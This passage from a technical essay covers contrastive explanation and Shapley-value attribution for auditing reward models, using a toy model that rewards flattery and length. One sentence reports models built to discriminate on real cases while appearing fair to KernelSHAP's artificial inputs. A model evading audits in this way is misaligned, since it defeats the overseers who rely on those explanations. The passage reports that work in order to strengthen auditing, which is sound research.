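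Another difficulty arises when there is only one case to examine. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer with falling mercury in which to look for the missing counterpart. Audits that compare two responses avoid this difficulty because a reward model scores each response in a separate run, and the auditor can inspect both runs. The difficulty still arises when an auditor asks why a single response scored 5 rather than 2.

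Lipton also asks whether the foil need only lack the cause, or whether the cause would also have had to produce the same effect in the foil's case. Germund Hesslow, whose account Miller summarises, requires the latter. On his account, a feature explains why one object has a property that the others lack if the object would not have had the property without the feature, and the others would have had it with the feature. This explains why we blame a barn fire on a dropped cigarette and not on oxygen, which is also present in barns that don't burn.

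The test is easy to run in the toy model. The property can be a score of at least 5, which the target has and all three foils lack.

| Foil | Feature only the target has | Target's score without it | Foil's score with it | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, short, flattering) | Correctness | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| A | Length | 6 | 4 | No |
| B (correct, short, plain) | Flattery | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| B | Length | 6 | 3 | No |
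| C (wrong, long, flattering) | Correctness | 4 | 5 | Yes |

Lipton's search for differences left two candidates against foil A, and Hesslow's test removes one of them. But the result depends on the threshold the auditor sets for a high score. If a score of 4 is enough, the target would still pass without being correct, and it would also pass without being long, so no single feature explains why the target passed and foil A did not. The question "Why did it score high?" therefore needs its own contrast, between scores that count as high and scores that don't.

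The last of Lipton's open problems concerns cases with several differences at once, especially when they have opposite effects. This is the usual situation in an audit, because two responses by different writers nearly always differ in many ways. Against foil B, flattery adds two points to the target and length takes one away. We can naturally say that the target won because of its flattery and despite its length, but Lipton gives no rule for weighing the two. Against foil A, whether length helps or hurts the target depends on whether the auditor lengthens foil A before or after correcting it. Unlike the philosophical accounts, attribution methods such as the Shapley value provide a rule for dividing the credit.

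### Foils that stand in for an altered target

"Why did A win and not B?" is an incompatible contrast because only one response can win a comparison. "Why did A score high and B low?" is a compatible contrast because both could have scored high. Questions about races and prizes are usually incompatible contrasts, while those about Smith and Jones and about famines in different countries are compatible. A reward model scores each response separately and the scores determine the winner, so explaining the compatible contrast also helps explain the incompatible one.

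Miller turns this distinction into two types of question. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", contrasts something that happened with something that did not. A bi-factual question, "Why P but Q?", contrasts two things that both happened, in different situations. He defines both with structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from others, so we can work out what would happen if one variable had a different value. For a reward model, the network can serve as the equations. "Why did A get 5 but B get 4?" is bi-factual because it compares two actual runs. "Why did the model prefer A rather than B?" is counterfactual because the model never preferred B.

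Miller also restates Lewis and Lipton in symbols, where c → P means "c causes P". Lewis looks for a c with c → P that would neither have caused Q nor been in Q's history if Q had happened. Lipton looks for a c with c → P that is in the history of P, and a counterpart c′ with c′ → Q that is missing from the actual history of not-Q. The explanation is then the difference between c and c′. Miller's example is an image classifier that labels a bird as a crow. The beak, wings and feathers are reasonable grounds for the label, but magpies have them too, so they don't explain why the classifier chose "crow" rather than "magpie". A good answer mentions the white markings that a magpie would have had. Similarly, an auditor should report both what the target had and what the foil lacked.

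Miller found plenty of work in artificial intelligence on "why not" questions, but most of it did not explicitly use the difference between the two cases. He knew of no work on bi-factual questions.

Lipton thinks that even when a question is about two actual cases, the second is typically a substitute for a case we can't observe. When we ask why Smith and not Jones developed paresis, we usually want to know about Smith. The ideal experiment would compare him with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but we can't observe that world, so we compare him with Jones instead.

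The substitute makes the question more definite. Asking only how things would have been different if Johnson had lost the race leaves too many possibilities. Specifying that he lost to Christie narrows them down. A foil also fixes part of the background, because whatever the two cases share stays the same in the comparison, including similarities nobody has noticed. In the toy model, six of the other seven responses score lower than the target, so "Why didn't it score lower?" could be about any of them. Choosing foil B holds correctness fixed, while foil C holds length and flattery fixed.

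In this sense, a human-written response that raters rejected can stand in for an altered version of A. The auditor asks why A beat it, but wants to know how A would have had to differ to lose. The more the rejected response shares with A, the better it serves as a substitute, and another person's answer may share little beyond the prompt. Even foil B, which differs from the target in only two features, is an imperfect substitute for the target without its flattery. That version would score 3, but foil B scores 4 because it is also shorter, so the target beats it by only 1 point even though the flattery is worth 2. A rewrite of A that changes only one feature would be closer to Lipton's ideal experiment.

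Sometimes, though, the auditor needs to know about a particular foil in its own right, with all its differences from the target. For example, if a developer samples two responses and keeps the higher-scoring one, foil B may be what users would otherwise have received.

### Explanations without contrasts

Other philosophers deny that contrasts are fundamental and analyse contrastive explanations in terms of ordinary ones. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) reviews their proposals. According to John Carroll and Temple, we explain "P rather than Q" by explaining P and, separately, explaining why Q did not happen. David-Hillel Ruben also requires a link between the two, originally that P prevented Q. Michael Strevens combines a causal explanation of P with a model of the most likely way Q could have happened. He requires that the actual events that contradict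 this model be causes of P. Christopher Hitchcock proposes that we explain P while taking it for granted that either P or Q happened.

Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, finds none of the proposals he examines fully satisfactory. Donald Trump became president in 2016 because he won a majority of the electoral votes, which is also why Hillary Clinton did not. But someone who asks why Trump won rather than Clinton wants to know why he got that majority. Ruben's original proposal fails when both alternatives can be true, as when two men could both have paresis.

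Gijsbers examines Lipton's more general argument that if a contrast is easier to explain than the plain fact, explaining the plain fact cannot be part of explaining the contrast. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* one evening when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers adds that a preference doesn't show how good anything is in absolute terms. A man who repeatedly stabs his own hand might say that putting it in a fire would hurt more. That would explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly why he is stabbing himself.

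A margin is a preference in this sense. The target's one-point lead over foil B is possible whether both responses are excellent or both are useless, so explaining the lead does not explain why the target is good.

Of the analyses above, Gijsbers thinks Hitchcock's can answer Lipton's argument. Given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his taste does explain which one. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure. Suppose raters choose among many responses and pick each with a probability proportional to exp(r). The probability that they picked A, given that they picked either A or B, is

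P(A | A or B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

No other response affects the result, and neither does any offset. If Hitchcock is right, an auditor who explains a margin is giving an ordinary explanation of why A was chosen, with "A or B" as background information. The auditor would still have to specify B, so only the terminology would change.

Temple and Carroll's analysis would have larger consequences if an auditor applied it to scores, explaining why A scored high, then why B scored low, and combining the two explanations. This would give different results for models M and N in the previous section, even though they have identical preferences, because the user's thank-you would appear in the explanation of each of model N's scores. Subtracting one explanation from the other would remove the thank-you, but that amounts to explaining the difference between the scores.

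A critic of contrastive explanation can treat "A scored higher than B" as a plain fact about two responses, with no "rather than" in it. Explaining that fact still requires looking at B, the foil. Reward audits therefore depend on the foil because of how preference training works, and they would do so even if every explanation were fundamentally non-contrastive.

The dispute matters more where a score means something by itself. If a model trained on ratings predicts a 3.2, a critic of contrasts can accept "because the answer is accurate and complete" as an explanation, while van Fraassen would first ask which other ratings the questioner has in mind. The same disagreement arises over a piece of copper that burns with a green flame. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argue that someone may want to know why it burned green without having another color in mind. A defender of contrasts can reply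 that the question means "green rather than not green", but Ruben regards that as a long-winded way of asking why it burned green.

Gijsbers thinks the two sides can agree. A full explanation of a fact would list everything that made a difference to it, and each contrastive explanation is a fragment of that list. Nobody ever has the full list, so in practice everyone works with fragments. Shan objects that, on this account, nobody ever gives a non-contrastive explanation, and many contrastive explanations contain several contrasts, so the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation may not be worth keeping.

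Reward models are unusual in that a developer can get close to a full explanation of a score by printing every weight and every intermediate number that led from the text to the reward. Lipton's example of a car that belches black smoke shows why such an explanation may be of little use. Even a complete account of the smoke would not tell the owner what to repair, because many of the smoke's causes also keep the engine running. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Likewise, most of the computation behind a flattering response's high score is also needed to score good answers correctly.

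An auditor who collects several fragments may still be unable to tell which explanation is true, as the toy model shows. Suppose the auditor doesn't know the formula but has measured the target's margins over foils A, B and C, which are 3, 1 and 1. The formula r = 4C + 2F + 2L − 3CL produces these margins, but so does r = C − F + 2L, which penalises flattery. Under the second formula, the target beats foil B because it is long and despite being flattering, the reverse of the true explanation. The auditor cannot tell from the three margins whether the model rewards or penalises flattery, but can find out by adding a fourth foil, the target with only its flattery removed. The target beats this foil by two points under the first formula and loses to it by one point under the second.

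## Shapley values and the choice of reference response

The target beats foil A by three points, and the two responses differ in correctness and length. Lipton's account gives no rule for dividing the three points between those features. Much of the software for explaining models uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the payoff of a joint effort among the participants.

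### Dividing one margin

Suppose there are m players, any subset S of them can form a coalition, and v(S) is that coalition's payoff, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty one. When player i joins S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of player i is the average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

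where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a game's payoff among its players that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total payoff (efficiency), and a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing (dummy). Two players who always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry). If a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those games (linearity).

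To explain a model, we treat its features as the players. The difficulty is that a feature cannot stay out of the game, since every response has some length. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, fill the gap with a reference input. Let f be the reward model with the prompt held fixed, x the target and r the reference response (no longer a reward). The composite z(x, r, S) takes the features in S from the target and all the others from the reference. The single-reference game is then

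v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r).

The payoff with all the features present is f(x) − f(r). When the reference is a foil, this difference is the margin, and the Shapley values divide it among the features.

Foil A is wrong, short and flattering, and scores 2. Correctness and length can be added to it in either order. Adding correctness first raises the score from 2 to 6, and adding length then lowers it to 5, so correctness contributes 4 and length −1. Adding length first raises the score from 2 to 4, and adding correctness then raises it to 5, so length contributes 2 and correctness 1. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 2.5 for correctness and 0.5 for length. Flattery gets 0 because both responses have it.

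Foil B is correct, short and plain, and scores 4. Length lowers a correct answer's score by one point whether or not the answer is flattering, and flattery always adds two points, so the order in which the two features are added doesn't change their Shapley values. Foil C differs from the target only in correctness, so the whole one-point margin is attributed to correctness.

| Foil | Margin | Correctness | Length | Flattery |
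|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, short, flattering) | 3 | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B (correct, short, plain) | 1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| C (wrong, long, flattering) | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 1.67 | +1.17 | −0.17 | +0.67 |

Length helps the target against foil A, hurts it against foil B and is irrelevant against foil C. All three results are exact and concern the same response and reward model.

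### Averaging over many foils

Most Shapley software uses a whole population of references, which it samples from a dataset. If R is a reference drawn at random from a distribution D, the game becomes

v_D(S) = E[f(z(x, R, S))] − E[f(R)],

where E is the average over D. Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 states that the Shapley values of this game are the averages of the Shapley values from the single-reference games:

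φ(v_D) = E[φ(v_R)], where v_R(S) = f(z(x, R, S)) − f(R).

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so v_D(S) = E[v_R(S)] for every coalition S. The game v_D is therefore a sum of single-reference games, each weighted by its reference's weight under D. Shapley values are linear in the game, so each feature's Shapley value in v_D is the same weighted sum of its values in the single-reference games.

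So an attribution against a population summarizes many separate comparisons, weighted by the population. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes a related point about SHAP, the most popular family of Shapley methods. SHAP software fills in absent features from a "background" dataset, so changing the background changes the quantity it estimates. For a reward model, the background is a foil distribution, even if the auditor just accepted the software's default.

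The last row of the table above is such a summary with equal weights. Length is worth half a point or a full point in two of the three comparisons, but these effects mostly cancel in the average. An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that length hardly matters, because −0.17 is small next to the other two numbers. Different weights would give a different average, possibly with the opposite sign.

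Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The model predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May, and the average attribution to the hour of day was only 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single-reference games. Its attribution was +140 against a group of references that averaged 28 rentals and −247 against a group that averaged 375. They advise checking the spread of the attributions before relying on the mean.

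The mean may also be imprecise because it is calculated from a sample of references. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the attributions and n is the number of references. The interval for the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 references and from 0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Using more references gives a more precise estimate of the mean but doesn't make the mean a better summary of the attributions.

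A second example uses the Adult Income dataset and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly asked why the model gave a highly educated person a prediction of only about 0.06. Education received an attribution of −0.01 when the person was compared with the whole dataset. Merrick and Taly then grouped the references by the attributions each one produced. Education received −0.47 against a group containing 2% of the data and +0.08 against another containing 28%. More than half of the references formed a group with an average prediction of 0.04. These people resembled the person in question, so comparisons with them explained almost nothing and pulled all the average attributions toward zero.

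When Merrick and Taly instead drew every feature value with equal probability, capital gains had an attribution of −0.79, which was nearly the whole explanation. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the dataset. Uniform sampling almost never draws exactly zero, so nearly every reference was someone with capital gains.

Merrick and Taly's third example concerns a high-income borrower whom a lending model gave a default risk of 0.28, too high for a loan. When the reference group was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts explained 0.10 of the 0.14 difference, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio received attributions of zero. When the reference group was accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, these three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly consider accepted applicants the better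 comparison, because a rejected applicant wants to know what set the application apart from the successful ones. An auditor can similarly compare a response with those raters rejected, or with those the policy would otherwise have produced.

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) applies this idea to an audit for racial bias. Courts in several US states use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its code is not public, so Watson trained a model to reproduce its risk scores and examined the 264 defendants with the highest scores. He compared them with two references: the whole dataset, and a group of 356 defendants aged 33 or younger who had at least one prior offence but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The attribution to race differed more between Black and white defendants with the second reference.

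Watson argues that the best reference is the one whose explanation is most useful to the person asking, given that person's goals and beliefs. This fits van Fraassen's view that the questioner supplies the contrast. In Watson's example of a young Black defendant deciding whether to sue, the narrower comparison group is preferable because it gives stronger evidence of bias and so makes suing look more worthwhile. This approach is risky for audits, because an auditor who chose foils this way would be selecting them for their results.

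### Filling in what is absent

Merrick and Taly also adapted Datta and colleagues' example of a moving company to show how much existing methods disagree. The company's hiring software considers whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well, and outputs 1 for "hire" or 0 for "don't hire". One version hires every man, and another hires only men who lift well. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. No applicant is a woman who lifts well.

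Both versions output 1 for a man who lifts well. Four methods, all based on Shapley values, explain this as follows.

| Method | Source of absent features | Hires every man: male, lifting | Hires men who lift well: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as first defined | Applicants who match on the features already present | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
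| QII | All applicants, each feature drawn separately | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| IME | Every value equally likely | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Some of these differences come from the average that each method starts from, and none comes from approximation. Since 90% of the applicants are men, the version that hires every man has an average output of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 to explain. If both sexes are equally likely, the average is 0.5, leaving 0.5 to explain. The second version depends on both features equally, yet three of the methods give lifting far more credit because good lifters are rarer than men among the applicants.

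In the first row, SHAP gives lifting half the credit even though the version that hires every man does not use lifting. SHAP, as first defined, uses a conditional reference, which fills in absent features from cases that match the target on the features already present. All the good lifters among the applicants are men, so once lifting is present, the only matching applicants are men and the average output rises to 1. KernelSHAP gives lifting no credit because it uses a marginal reference, which draws absent features from the whole population regardless of which features are present.

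Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal reference on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding features are related in the outside world. To find out what an input does, we should set it to a value and keep the usual distribution of the other inputs, without letting them change to match. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal reference. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees and advises against conditional references when features are correlated.

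Their simplest example can be turned into a reward model. Suppose r = 4C, so the model ignores length, and half of the responses in the foil distribution are correct and long while the other half are wrong and short. A correct, long target scores 4, two points above the average. A marginal reference attributes both points to correctness, while a conditional reference attributes one to correctness and one to length, because every long response in the distribution is correct. An auditor using the conditional reference would report a length bias that the model doesn't have.

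In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten available features, but with a conditional reference the other seven received credit too. If no other case in the data shares any feature value with the target, fixing any one feature leaves only the target, and all the features receive the same attribution. The proof that the Shapley value is unique doesn't rule out a conditional reference, because it applies only after someone has chosen the game. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend replacing the values of absent features with those of one stated baseline, which is the single-reference game.

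Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on what one wants to explain. In a lending example, they trained a model to predict defaults and then improved each applicant's record by setting features to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal attributions. Applicants want to know what would change the decision, and changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction.

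Their second example concerns gene activity in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Here the conditional attributions identified more of the 40 genes because they also credited genes the model did not use, which is useful to a biologist who cares about the genes rather than the particular model.

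By this standard, an audit of a reward model needs the marginal reference, since the aim is to learn what the model will reward. A researcher who uses the reward model only to learn what raters value might prefer the conditional reference.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both references have serious faults. With a conditional reference, the result depends on which features the auditor lists. In the example of r = 4C, correctness gets two points if it is the only feature listed and one if length is also listed. Two auditors could therefore report different amounts of bias in the same model because one listed a redundant feature.

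With a marginal reference, the composites may be unlike anything the model saw in training. In a subject where correct answers are always long, a short, correct response may not exist, so the model's score for one is weak evidence of how it treats real responses. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

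Choosing one foil removes part of this dilemma, because with no population to average over, the auditor doesn't have to decide between conditional and marginal averages. But the auditor still needs the composites, and each has to be a response that somebody could plausibly write.

Kumar and colleagues also question the contrast that Shapley values draw. Shapley values against a population explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average of f, but there may be no input whose output is the average. For example, foils A, B and C have an average score of 3.33, and none of the eight possible responses in the toy model has that score. Merrick and Taly's method avoids this problem by using specific references. But Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging every possible contrast is a sensible way to summarize them, since people who ask for explanations usually find some contrasts more meaningful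 than others.

Their next objection applies even with a single, well-chosen foil. A positive Shapley value doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the score, or even that removing it would lower the score. Length gets +0.5 against foil A, but shortening the target would raise its score from 5 to 6. The +0.5 is the average of the effects of lengthening a wrong answer (+2) and a correct one (−1), and only the second effect applies to the target, which is correct.

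This is a good reason not to treat a Shapley value as advice on how to change a response, but a weaker reason not to compute one. The calculation already produces the marginal contributions, so an auditor can report those as well. "Length adds two points if the answer is wrong and takes one away if it is correct" is more useful than "+0.5". But with ten features, each feature has 512 marginal contributions, so the auditor needs some kind of summary.

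### Subtracting two separate attributions

An auditor can explain each response separately against a neutral reference and subtract one explanation from the other, but the reference still affects how the margin is divided, so this does not avoid the choice of a foil. The subtraction cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt, and the result always adds up to the margin.

For the same target and foil A, if the reference is the response whose features are all zero (wrong, short and plain), the target's five points divide into 2.5 for correctness, 0.5 for length and 2 for flattery. Foil A's two points all come from flattery. Subtracting foil A's values from the target's leaves 2.5 for correctness and 0.5 for length, the same as in the direct comparison.

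Now let the reference be (1, 0, 0), which is correct, short and plain and scores 4. The target scores one point more, with 2 from flattery and −1 from length. Foil A scores two points less, with 2 from flattery and −4 from being incorrect. Subtracting foil A's values from the target's gives 0 − (−4) = 4 for correctness and −1 − 0 = −1 for length.

| Reference for both responses | Correctness | Length | Flattery | Total |
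|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short, plain (0, 0, 0) | +2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct, short, plain (1, 0, 0) | +4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong, long, plain (0, 1, 0) | +1 | +2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is always three points, but because correctness and length interact, length may have helped or hurt the target, depending on the reference. With (1, 0, 0) as the reference, the calculation measures correctness only in short responses, where it adds four points, and length only in correct responses, where it subtracts one. With (0, 1, 0), it measures correctness only in long responses and length only in wrong ones. If the toy model had no interaction term, each feature's contribution would be its coefficient times the difference between the two responses, and every reference would give the same answer.

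*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zero baseline, though it may seem neutral, can mislead because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If the auditor had recorded brevity instead of length, with 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one, the all-zero response would be wrong, long and plain, and the subtraction would give the last row of the table instead of the first. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) want every study to report the reference, which answers the question "Compared to what?", along with other choices.

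If the question is why the target beat foil A, then foil A is the obvious reference, and using it directly leaves no third response to choose. (PREF-SHAP, a Shapley method for preference models, also explains pairs directly.)

### When the features are words

All these calculations require the target and the foil to have the same features with different values, but two freely written responses to a prompt don't line up like that. The seventh word of one has no counterpart in the other, and a text that alternated words from the target and the foil would be nonsense. The composite z(x, r, S) therefore has no obvious meaning for a pair of real texts.

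Most methods for text avoid the problem by deleting words. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "I like apples", which a reward model scores at 2.1. The model also scores subsets of the three words, kept in their original order, and each word's Shapley value is computed from these scores. A text with k words has 2^k subsets, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. Most subsets of a longer text are also fragments that no person or language model would write as a response, and the preference data doesn't show how good they are.

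*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of players by dividing short responses into tokens, medium ones into phrases and long ones into sentences. To score a coalition, it keeps the coalition's units in place and fills the other positions with blank spaces. It also groups neighbouring units and usually adds or removes a whole group at once. With this approximation, called the Owen value, the number of scores needed grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially. In one film review, the word "moving" received +4.0 and "disturbing" −0.5.

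SCAR is a training method that helps the policy learn faster. The policy normally receives its reward only at the end of a response, but SCAR divides the reward among the parts that contributed to it. Cao and colleagues prove that this doesn't change which policy is optimal. In their experiments, a language model judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard RLHF 61% of the time, and SCAR's answers to instructions 56% of the time. These results show that the division is useful for training, but not that it explains the reward well.

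For an auditor, the problem lies in how SCAR treats the empty coalition. Cao and colleagues set its payoff to zero, although a reward model would give a completely blank response some score b, which is generally not zero. Compare SCAR's game with the single-reference game whose reference is the blank response. SCAR's payoffs are higher by b for every coalition except the empty one. In a game that consisted only of this difference, whichever unit joined first would contribute b and the others nothing. Each of the N units comes first equally often, so each would get b/N. By linearity, then,

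SCAR's share for a unit = its share against the blank response + b/N.

Exact Shapley values divide b, the score of the blank response, equally among the sentences, though the Owen value may not. Preference data do not determine b, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes no preference. If that constant were 100, each sentence of a ten-sentence response would gain 10 points, and a sentence with a share of −3 would have one of +7. The ranking of the sentences would stay the same. An auditor can therefore use these shares to find the strongest and weakest sentences, but should subtract b before interpreting their signs.

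Even after that correction, the foil is an empty response. An auditor who wants to know why the target beat another response would have to subtract one response's shares from the other's, but the sentences of the two responses don't correspond. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial responses meaningfully.

Another objection, from Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *ShapE-GRPO*, is that the Shapley value treats players as an unordered set, but swapping two words or sentences usually changes the meaning of a text. They conclude that words and sentences are unsuitable as players. In their setting, a single response contains several suggestions for the user, and the reward is the rating of the best one, whatever their order, so they treat each suggestion as a player. If three suggestions have ratings of 5, 4 and 3, the total reward is 5,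 and the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

This objection is less damaging to SCAR than it may appear, because the Shapley formula needs only one payoff for each subset of players, and SCAR provides it by keeping every unit in its original position. The formula averages over the orders in which units enter the calculation, not their order on the page. The resulting share measures what a sentence contributes in its original position, so an auditor can't use it to infer what the sentence would have been worth elsewhere. Using whole suggestions as players avoids the issue but measures something different, namely how much each suggestion added to the set. That amount also depends on the other suggestions. Without the one rated 5, the share of the one rated 4 would rise from 1.5 to 2.5.

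Unlike words, shared attributes such as correctness, length and flattery can be matched between the two responses. Using them also keeps the number of players small and gives explanations in terms a developer can use. But a reward model scores text, not lists of attributes, so the auditor has to estimate what a correct, short, flattering response would score, perhaps by fitting a simpler model to many responses with known attributes. The Shapley values then explain the simpler model, so they describe the reward model only as well as the simpler model fits it, and they miss the effect of anything not on the list.

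Alternatively, the auditor can have someone write the missing composites. For the target and foil A, this takes two new texts, one that corrects foil A's mistake without making it longer and one that lengthens it without correcting it. In the toy model these would score 6 and 4, and the Shapley formula needs only these scores and those of the two original responses. Each score belongs to a complete response to the prompt, so the reward model never has to score a fragment. With k differences, the auditor needs 2^k − 2 new texts, or 1,022 for ten differences, though sampling some of the orders can reduce that number. A writer who corrects a mistake may also change the tone or the length, in which case the composite no longer isolates the intended feature.

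## Attribution and patching inside the reward model

Two freely written responses don't line up word for word, but the same network processes both. An auditor can therefore compare the activity of each part of the network on the target and on the foil, without deleting words or writing new texts. Attribution methods calculate how much each part contributed to the margin. Activation patching replaces a part's activity on one response with its activity on another and measures the change in the reward.

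### Contrastive explanations of language models

Researchers first developed contrastive attribution for models that choose among several outputs. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies it to text classifiers. The method erases a feature of the text and projects the classifier's internal representation to keep only the part that separates two labels. Comparing the two labels' probabilities before and after the erasure shows how much the feature favored one label over the other.

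Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the idea to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking". A standard gradient method gives most of the credit to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model chose this verb. When the foil is "crying", the contrastive method credits "dog", and when the foil is "walking", it credits "stop". The only change to the method is to subtract the foil's score before computing the gradient:

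g*(xᵢ) = ∇ [q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)],

where q is the model's score for a word, y_t is the target word, y_f is the foil, and the gradient is with respect to the input word xᵢ.

In a test of whether these explanations help people predict the model, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favored. GPT-2 was right only half the time, so knowing the correct word didn't help. Across 4,000 guesses, the students' accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with one gradient method, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. It was 63.1% with a method that erases words and 64.6% with the contrastive version of that method. The gains from making the explanations contrastive are statistically significant but small. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because the students were choosing between the same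 two words that the explanation compared.

Yin and Neubig explained GPT-2's predictions against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils that produced similar explanations. For the target "black", one group consisted mostly of colors and another mostly of nationalities and places. The model uses different parts of the text to choose "black" over "white" than to choose it over "Italian".

A language model scores the target word and the foil word in a single run on one text. Each word's score is the product of its own weights with the last hidden state h, so the contrast is (w_t − w_f)·h. A reward model has one weight vector w and runs separately on each of two texts, A and B, so the contrast is w·(h_A − h_B). The foil therefore affects the contrast through the hidden state, and any part of the network that treats the two texts differently can contribute.

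### Splitting the margin among components

Each layer of a typical language model has two components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total. Nadaf's software multiplies each addition at the last token by the reward head's weights:

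r = w·embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b,

where embed is the token's initial list of numbers, attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of the two components in layer ℓ, and b is a constant. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the constant. Subtracting the foil's contributions from the target's splits the margin in the same way.

The constant b always cancels in this subtraction, and the embedding term cancels if both responses end with the same token, such as an end marker. The contribution of any component that adds the same amount to both rewards also cancels. Preference training leaves an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which cancels in the total but may not cancel within each component. If one component adds 100 points to the target and another adds 100 to the foil, the margin is unaffected, but the attribution is +100 for the first component and −100 for the second.

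The network also complicates attribution by rescaling the final hidden state before the reward head is applied. Suppose a component adds 6 to both responses, but the network divides the target's hidden state by 2 and the foil's by 3. The component then contributes 3 points to the target's reward and 2 to the foil's, so it appears to explain 1 point of the margin even though it added the same amount to both responses. Nadaf treats the rescaling as part of w and considers the resulting inconsistency small.

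Stopping the sum after each layer shows where in the network the margin builds up. Nadaf did this for two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, on about 695 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. In Skywork, the margin first reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78% and varied much more between pairs. The ArmoRM results are more approximate because the model scores 19 qualities and weights them according to the prompt, and Nadaf replaced these weights with a simple average.

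The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. Each of the hundreds of foils came with its own prompt and target, so this result doesn't show how the attribution for one target changes with the foil. It also reveals little about which qualities the models reward. In Skywork, the lists of leading components for any two categories overlapped by at least 82%, so mostly the same components contribute most to the margin whether the better response is safer or more correct.

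### Swapping activity between two responses

In activation patching, the auditor runs the network on the target, then on the foil, then on the target again with one component's activity replaced by its activity on the foil. If the reward changes a lot, the component carries part of the difference between the two inputs, as *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) explains. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the second input, here the foil, "essentially defines the task".

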